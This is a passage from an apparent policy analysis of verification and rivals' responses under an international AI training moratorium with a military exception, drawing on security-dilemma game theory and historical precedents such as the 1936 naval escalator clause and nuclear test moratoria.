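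Either way, searching for buildings cannot enforce a limit as low as the moratorium's 10^24 operations. A hidden site with 1,000 chips could exceed it within a month. A site with 10,000 could perform about 1.2 × 10^26 operations in a year, more than A's entire allowance for exempt runs. To reach the scale of today's largest models, the state would need a larger site or much more time, which would increase the risk of discovery. Searches are therefore better at preventing a secret frontier programme than at enforcing the moratorium's limit.

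Several other sources of evidence can narrow the gap. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests infrared images, electricity records and customs data. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) notes that a state could keep undeclared chips in a secret room at a declared data centre, so inspectors should check the building as well as the listed equipment.

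Tracking the chips themselves is more promising, because very few companies can make them. Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to its data centre, and Koopmanschap and Barten think this would still work even as the computation needed for a dangerous model fell. Chips sold before the agreement are harder to track. The research organisation Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace most of the rest, but that would still leave around a million unaccounted for. Most of these probably belong to ordinary businesses, but some might belong to a defence ministry, especially if it had classified the purchase.

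The people who work on a training run may be easier to find than the buildings that house it. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, 85 as core contributors, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini. Any employee might report a violation, so Baker and colleagues suggest that employees regularly visit an office that the verifying country protects, where they could speak privately. But a classified programme would employ fewer people, choose them for their loyalty and punish them for talking to foreigners. It might need even fewer in future, as AI takes over more of the research.

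*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check for forbidden research, including whistleblower rewards, interviews and sting operations. Scher also reports that developers worked out about half of the new methods in the Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 models with fewer than eight H100-equivalents. No known technique could find every cluster of that size in the world. A military laboratory could therefore continue much of its research in secret, even if it could not secretly train a frontier model.

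### Chips on military bases

All of these checks become harder if a government puts its AI chips on a military base. This is plausible, since in October 2025 the US Air Force invited companies to lease land on five of its bases for AI data centres.

Many of the usual warning signs mean little on a military base. Guards, fences, large buildings and backup generators are all normal there. If the base produces its own electricity, no outside company has records of how much it uses. The armed forces can also keep foreign aircraft away, so rivals have to rely mostly on satellites. Rivals already use satellites to watch bases closely and would probably notice a large new building, so a base is better at hiding what a data centre's chips are doing than at hiding the data centre itself.

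Inspectors would also have to pass other secrets to reach the chips. Managed access would protect those secrets, but the host would have many more legitimate reasons to use it on a military base than elsewhere, so a delay that would look suspicious at a commercial data centre would be routine. Measuring equipment raises similar problems, since a power meter for the whole base would pick up radars and workshops as well as AI chips, and a network gateway might carry military orders. Scher and colleagues list chips that the treaty body could switch off remotely as a possible verification method, but a military would be unlikely to want them in a computer that also helped to defend the base.

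The lighter inspections that Scher and colleagues allow at sensitive sites would therefore apply to the buildings about which B had the least other evidence. The parties could partly avoid this problem by requiring any large military cluster to stand apart from other military facilities, with its own entrance, power line and network connection. Inspectors could then reach and measure the cluster without learning much about anything else. A would have to pay for a separate building and give up some of the base's protection.

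## How rivals respond when one state invokes the exception

If Country A housed its exempt programme in a separate building with its own power line, Country B could count the programme's chips. But B still could not tell whether the navy's finished model could be used to break into the computer systems on B's ships. B might respond with an exempt training run of its own, even if neither country wanted a military training race.

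*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis 1978) gives the standard account of how a state that arms for its own safety often makes other states less safe, whether or not it means to. Britain, for example, needed a navy strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy could also raid other states' coasts and cut off their colonies. Germany built a fleet partly in response, and Britain saw that fleet as a threat.

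The dilemma's severity depends on whether states can tell defensive arms from offensive ones, and on whether attacking is easier or cheaper than defending. Jervis combines these two conditions into four situations.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals cannot tell defensive arms from offensive | Most dangerous, since any arming looks like a threat and waiting is risky | Arming still alarms rivals, but they can protect themselves at moderate cost |
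| Rivals can tell them apart | A peaceful state can show its intentions, but an aggressor has an edge | Safest |

### Where a classified run falls

A classified run does badly on the first condition, as B's doubts about the navy's model show. Vaynman and Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, point out that armed forces can convert AI to a new use within hours because it consists of software and data. Even a true claim that a model is defensive might therefore soon become false.

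A moratorium eases the main concern, that military AI is hard to tell from civilian AI, because any lawful training run above the limit must be military. But it also undermines the expectation that AI breakthroughs will stay visible. That expectation assumes that companies make the breakthroughs and want to advertise them, while an exempt laboratory would have strong reasons to keep them secret.

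Experts disagree on the second condition. James Fearon, a political scientist writing in the same collection, doubts that even human-level AI would let a state destroy a nuclear rival's forces in a first strike or reliably block a counterattack. The rival could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep its systems off networks, and the attacker could never rehearse the attack under real conditions. If he is right, a nuclear-armed B could tolerate a lead for A. His argument offers less reassurance about hacking, where attackers can practise and lose little if an attempt fails.

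Karl Mueller, a RAND researcher, argues that stability depends on what leaders believe, rightly or wrongly, that AI can do. Miles Brundage warns that a government might feel it had to strike first if it thought a rival was close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent. Sarah Kreps, unlike Brundage, thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which states are unsure what their rivals have. Her argument is especially strong against classified training runs, because secrecy leaves a rival's leaders with little evidence to counter their worst guess.

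### A game with four outcomes

The payoffs in this table illustrate the effect of that uncertainty and are not estimates of what real governments want. Each state either restrains itself or trains under its exemption. Each cell gives A's payoff and then B's.

| | B restrains itself | B trains |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains itself | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A trains | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both states prefer mutual restraint to any other outcome, perhaps because they fear losing control of a powerful model. Jervis takes the same order of preferences from Rousseau's stag hunt, in which hunters who work together eat well, but a hunter who doubts the others leaves to chase a rabbit.

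If A thinks B will restrain itself with probability *p*, the expected value to A is 4*p* from restraint and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2, from training. Restraint is better for A only if 4*p* is greater than *p* + 2, which requires A to think the probability that B will restrain itself is more than two-thirds.

At first, each government is 80% confident that the other won't train. Restraint has an expected value of 3.2 and training 2.8, so neither trains. Then the parties add a clause that permits classified runs without notice. Even before anyone uses it, each government's confidence drops to 60%. Restraint now has an expected value of 2.4 and training 2.6, so both train. Each ends up with 2 instead of the 4 from mutual restraint, although neither has cheated. Once each government realises that the other is reasoning the same way, its confidence falls well below 60%.

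The two-thirds threshold depends on the payoffs.

| Change to the payoffs | How sure a state must be before it restrains itself |
|---|---|
| None | 67% |
| Restraint against a rival that trains pays 1, not 0 | 50% |
| Training by both sides pays 1, not 2 | 50% |
| Restraint against a rival that trains pays −8 | 91% |
| Training against a restrained rival pays 5, not 3 | It never restrains itself |

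Jervis thinks fear of being exploited, the outcome with a payoff of 0 here, is the main driver of the security dilemma. A state can wait to see what its rival does if it could survive being cheated, but not if it expects one secret training run to decide everything. A state with that expectation is closer to the row that requires 91% confidence, and intelligence agencies are rarely that sure what a rival is doing inside a classified building.

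The last row is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by training whatever the other does. Restraint is still possible if the game repeats. If each state would answer a violation by training in every later round, a violator gains 1 once and then loses 2 a round, so restraint is rational as long as a government values each round at least a third as much as the one before it. This works for tariffs, which governments can raise again next year, but it would not work for AI training if the first successful run ended the contest.

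Advisers can also bias the choice by leaving out an option. Jervis cites a 1903 British army memorandum on railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compared what would happen if Britain built one, if Russia did, or if both did, and favoured building. It omitted the possibility that neither would build. Defence staff would probably make the same mistake if a minister asked them only "Should we match their run?"

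### Information can make a race more dangerous

Even if doubt undermines restraint, *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, gives a reason for caution about more openness as a remedy. In their model, several teams with some level of capability race to build the first transformative AI. Each team chooses its level of safety, from 0 to 1, and more safety slows it down. The fastest team wins, and its level of safety is the chance that the world avoids disaster. "Enmity" measures how much a team minds a rival winning safely. At an enmity of 1, the team considers that outcome as bad as a disaster.

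Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that more teams and more enmity raise the danger. They were surprised to find that the danger also rises when teams know more about one another's capabilities.

In the two-team case, suppose both teams know that one leads by 0.3 and that enmity is 1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the follower could choose just under 0.2, finish first and have about a 20% chance of a safe victory. The follower prefers that to losing, so the leader must lower its safety level to 0.3 to stay ahead. In general, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity. If capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average lead is a third, so the average chance of disaster is about 67%. When neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own, both choose a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%.

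In this model, a leader that learns it is ahead by more than 0.5, which happens a quarter of the time, can relax and is safer than if it had not known. Information does the most harm when it reveals that the race is close, and some analysts think the United States and China are only months apart.

The model concerns states that are already racing and that learn how capable their rivals are. In the stag hunt, it is useful to know whether the rival is racing at all. An exception should therefore require A to show that it is within its ceiling, but not to show how good its AI model is.

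Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) models a tradeoff in arms inspections. Inspections have to reveal enough to expose cheating, but what they reveal can also help a rival attack. In the model, an agreement is possible only if some level of inspection exposes cheating without leaving the inspected state too vulnerable. Counting chips may meet both conditions, but inspecting training code probably does not.

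### Battleships and the escalator clause

In the Second London Naval Treaty of March 1936, Britain, France and the United States limited battleships to 35,000 tons. Japan had walked out of the talks, so they added an escalator clause to let them respond if a rival armed. If a state outside the treaty built a larger ship, each party could exceed the limit as far as it considered necessary for its national security, but it first had to notify the others and consult them on how to keep the increase small.

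In February 1938 the three governments asked Japan to confirm that it was not building above the limit, and Japan refused to disclose its plans. The three invoked the clause at the end of March with only this refusal and rumours to go on, and no proof of a larger ship. In June they agreed on a new limit of 45,000 tons.

Their suspicion was correct. Japan had begun building the *Yamato* the previous November, with a displacement of more than 60,000 tons and 18-inch guns. States can't respond proportionately without knowing what they are responding to, so the new limit was a guess, and it was much too low to match the ship that had prompted it.

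The clause moderated the response for a while. Britain said it would stop at 40,000 tons, and France at 35,000 as long as no other power in continental Europe went higher. The United States designed its next class of battleships for the full 45,000. But the treaty had no procedure for lowering the limit again, and the Second World War ended the system the following year. Eighteen months was too short a trial to show whether the increase would have stayed under control.

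Battleships also took years to build, so a three-month wait for consultation did the parties little harm. A training run far above the moratorium's limit could finish before such a consultation ended.

### The test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

The Soviet Union announced a halt to its nuclear tests in March 1958, just after finishing a test series. The United States and Britain completed their own tests that year and stopped at the end of October, when talks on a test ban began. The Soviet Union tested twice more in the first days of November. President Eisenhower said this released the United States from its promise, but he kept it. All three then stopped testing for almost three years, without a treaty or inspectors.

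France was not part of the nuclear testing moratorium. It exploded its first bomb in February 1960 and tested three more times by April 1961. The Soviet Union warned that it might resume testing if France continued, but the moratorium lasted about 18 months after the first French test.

American scientists had a secret exception of their own. From 1960, Los Alamos carried out "hydronuclear" experiments, in which real bomb materials undergo so little fission that it releases less energy than a pound of TNT, to learn whether an accident could set off a warhead. Eisenhower approved the work, and the public learned of it only decades later. The experiments had a modest purpose and led no country to resume testing, but if news of them had leaked, Soviet officials would have had to take American scientists' word for how small the explosions were.

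On 30 August 1961, during the Berlin crisis, the Soviet government announced that it would end its moratorium on nuclear testing, citing French tests among its reasons. It tested two days later and carried out more than 50 tests in just over two months, including the largest nuclear explosion in history. It must have been preparing for months while its diplomats were still negotiating. The United States took two weeks to resume testing underground and almost eight months to resume in the atmosphere. The two countries carried out so many tests in 1962 that it became the busiest year of nuclear testing ever.

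The nuclear test moratorium survived an outsider's tests and a secret experiment with tiny yields, but it collapsed within days when a principal rival began a large test programme. It had also stopped only the explosions, leaving states free to prepare for more. An AI training moratorium that let each military keep 100,000 idle chips and a team on standby would have the same weakness, though a state that kept nothing ready would be badly placed if its rival resumed training.

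### Secret tests and the order of October 2025

The current dispute is about whether the nuclear powers still observe a later halt to nuclear testing. The United States last exploded a nuclear device in 1992, Russia (then the Soviet Union) in 1990 and China, officially, in 1996. All three signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which does not define a nuclear explosion. The United States interprets the treaty as a zero-yield ban, which forbids even a tiny self-sustaining chain reaction. In 2019 the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency said Russia was probably not keeping to that standard, which Russia denied.

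In February 2026 the State Department's Christopher Yeaw gave details of a nuclear test that he said China had conducted on 22 June 2020, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Reveals New Details of Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test*. A seismic station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event at the Lop Nor test site, 720 kilometres away. Yeaw believed that China had muffled the explosion by setting it off inside a large underground chamber, a technique called "decoupling".

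China called the charge entirely unfounded. Robert Floyd, who heads the treaty's monitoring organisation, said the station had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart. Both were far smaller than an explosion equivalent to 500 tonnes of TNT, the smallest the system can reliably detect, so these data alone could not establish the cause. *Sprengstoff für die internationale Sicherheit*, an analysis by Rombach and Wirth from a German foreign-policy institute, also treats the accusation as unconfirmed.

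American officials think China broke its moratorium on nuclear testing, while China Daily's *Holding the line* (2026) celebrates the moratorium's 30 years as a record of restraint and reliability. Inspectors could settle the question, but the Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026) explains that the test-ban treaty's short-notice inspections cannot begin until the treaty enters into force.

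By the time Yeaw spoke, President Trump had already acted on such suspicions. On 30 October 2025, minutes before meeting Xi Jinping, he wrote that he had ordered tests "on an equal basis" because of other countries' testing programmes, according to TRT World's *Trump orders US to start testing nuclear weapons*. He could have meant nuclear explosions or missile test flights, which Russia had just conducted. In the podcast *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, the arms-control analysts Lewis and Stein (2025) noted that he had given the order to the Pentagon, although the Department of Energy handles warhead tests, and that his officials' later statements did not clear up the confusion.

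China urged the United States to keep its moratorium on nuclear testing, according to TRT World's *Russia and China alarmed by US resumption of nuclear testing*. According to his spokesman, cited by the Greek news site Reporter, Vladimir Putin warned that Russia would test if any other country did. The US order that prompted this threat was ambiguous, as was the evidence behind it, and no country had yet openly tested a bomb.

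More than a year later, no government had announced a nuclear explosion in response. On 30 September 2026, the agency that maintains American warheads set off a large chemical explosive underground in Nevada to improve detection of decoupled tests (NNSA, 2026). The United States had still not said clearly whether it would resume explosive testing, according to Türkiye Gazetesi's *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar*. In November, Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons company Anduril, was still arguing for explosive testing on the grounds that nobody knows how modern electronics would withstand a nuclear blast (Townhall, *Here's Why Palmer Luckey Thinks the US Needs to Start Testing Nuclear*, 2026).

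Part of the delay is technical. Euronews cites a Congressional Research Service estimate that the United States would need 24 to 36 months to prepare a nuclear test. The United States also has more to lose than its rivals from a return to testing. It has already carried out 1,054 tests and can simulate warheads on supercomputers. The experts in Losey (2025) agreed that if it resumed testing, other countries would follow and use the chance to catch up. In the game's terms, the United States gains less from testing while its rivals hold back than from everyone continuing to hold back.

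Diplomacy has helped a little. In October 2026 the Trump administration was pressing China for reciprocal visits to nuclear sites (Atwood and Winkie, 2026, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits amid concerns*). In November, Trump, Xi and Putin promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but they set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks (The Korea Times, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*).

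The testing halt has survived this dispute so far, but that is only mildly reassuring for a training moratorium. A state that lost confidence in a rival's restraint could start a large training run on existing chips the same day, without a 24-month delay in which to reconsider.

### Exceptions that did not spread

States have several times kept to a restriction when another state broke it or refused to join. France and China refused to join the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 and tested in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union did not resume atmospheric testing. They were far ahead in warhead design and could still test underground.

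The nuclear testing moratoriums of the 1990s are a closer parallel. In July 1993 President Clinton extended the American moratorium and said that if another country tested, he would order preparations to do the same. China tested that October. Clinton ordered the preparations but never held a test, and he extended the moratorium again the following March. China tested six more times before stopping in July 1996, and France carried out six tests in 1995 and 1996. Russia, Britain and the United States still did not resume testing. They had large, well-tested arsenals, and new tests would have put at risk a permanent ban that was within reach.

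India held nuclear tests on 11 and 13 May 1998, and Pakistan followed on 28 May despite American pressure and offers of aid. Pakistan lacked a margin of safety because it had fought three wars with India and had never openly tested a weapon. The five older nuclear powers, which India's tests threatened much less, did not respond with tests of their own.

Some exceptions fail to spread because few states want them. South Korea, which had no large whaling fleet that depended on scientific permits, said in 2012 that it would issue them as Japan did, but dropped the plan within months after protests abroad.

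States therefore continued to show restraint when they could tolerate being exploited, had a substitute for what they gave up, or expected to lose something valuable by following a rival. By these standards, the United States and China could probably tolerate an exempt training run by France or India that stayed well below the frontier. Each would find it much harder to tolerate an exempt run by the other. Existing models are a partial substitute for training new ones, as underground nuclear tests were for atmospheric ones, but they would become less adequate with every exempt run a rival completed.

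### Notice, matching and milder responses

Notice could remove the reason to train first by letting B respond in time. Suppose B sees A's choice before making its own. If A restrains itself, B does too, because restraint gives it 4 and training gives it 3. If A trains, B also trains, because training gives it 2 and restraint gives it 0. A is then choosing between 4 for restraint and 2 for training, so it should restrain itself. The 120 days' notice in the composite clause above comes close to this arrangement. If both navies had 8,000 chips ready and B gave notice the day after A, B would finish a run of the same size one day later.

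If every exempt run requires notice, silence also becomes evidence of restraint. Suppose B is only 60% sure that A is restrained, and that B would learn of three-quarters of exempt runs through notice, inspectors or spies. If B hears nothing, the chance that A is restrained is 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25), or 86%, well above the two-thirds that B needs. Exposing just over a quarter of exempt runs would be enough. But if B's payoff from being exploited is −8, B has to be 91% sure, and about 85% of exempt runs would have to be exposed. Notice therefore helps least when governments think one run could be decisive.

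Giving notice of an exempt run can also prompt other states to seek their own. B's admirals may never have thought of asking for one until A announced its run. This is harmful, though less so than the suspicion that would follow if B discovered the run by itself. A's officials can limit the harm by describing the run modestly. Mueller advises a government that is ahead not to oversell what AI will do for its military power, which is difficult if its leaders are also trying to impress voters and investors.

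Governments could agree in advance that if one party uses the exception, the others may suspend the training limit too. They would need to write this into the agreement, because the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets states suspend a treaty after a material breach, and lawfully invoking an exception is not a breach. A similar problem arose in trade law after the United States imposed steel tariffs in 2018. China and Turkey answered with their own tariffs, arguing that the rules on emergency import protection allowed them to rebalance. WTO panels ruled against both in 2023 because the United States had acted under the security exception, to which those rules did not apply.

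A matching clause might read: "If a Party conducts an exempt run, any other Party may conduct one of no more than the same verified size within 12 months." In the two-state game, this should discourage A from invoking the exception, because A can no longer expect to be the only one training. The clause resembles the escalator clause, but it limits the size of the response instead of letting each party judge what it needs.

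Verification is essential because each state may otherwise assume that the other is understating its compute. Suppose state A declares a training run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and state B assumes that the true figure is twice that and trains accordingly. A then makes the same assumption about B. After five such doublings, the latest run is 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP. Inspectors can count chips to get an upper bound on each state's compute, which could stop this escalation.

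Matching becomes more dangerous as the number of parties grows. To use invented figures, if each exempt run carried a 1% risk of producing a model that escaped human control, runs by ten states would carry a risk of about 10%. For anyone who fears a misaligned superintelligence, a right to match legally permits more states to repeat the mistake. The right is easier to defend if the main fear is that one power will dominate the others.

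Responses that involve no training avoid this problem. B could be allowed extra inspections of A's facility, A could lose part of its next yearly allowance, or suppliers could withhold chips from A. The Nevada experiment is a modest example, since the United States responded to a suspected secret test by trying to get better at detecting such tests. These mild responses suit an exempt run that stays within its ceiling, but they would not satisfy a government that believed its survival was at stake, which might turn to sabotage instead.

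The parties could therefore agree to respond in stages. Notice from A would first trigger extra inspections and talks, perhaps through a channel like the one the United States and China are setting up for AI incidents. B would gain the right to match A's run only if inspectors could not confirm its size or found it above the ceiling. B would have to wait a few weeks for that finding, but could prepare its own chips in the meantime. Any right to match should also lapse after a year unless the parties renew it, because the naval powers of 1938 had agreed on how to raise their limit but not on how to lower it.
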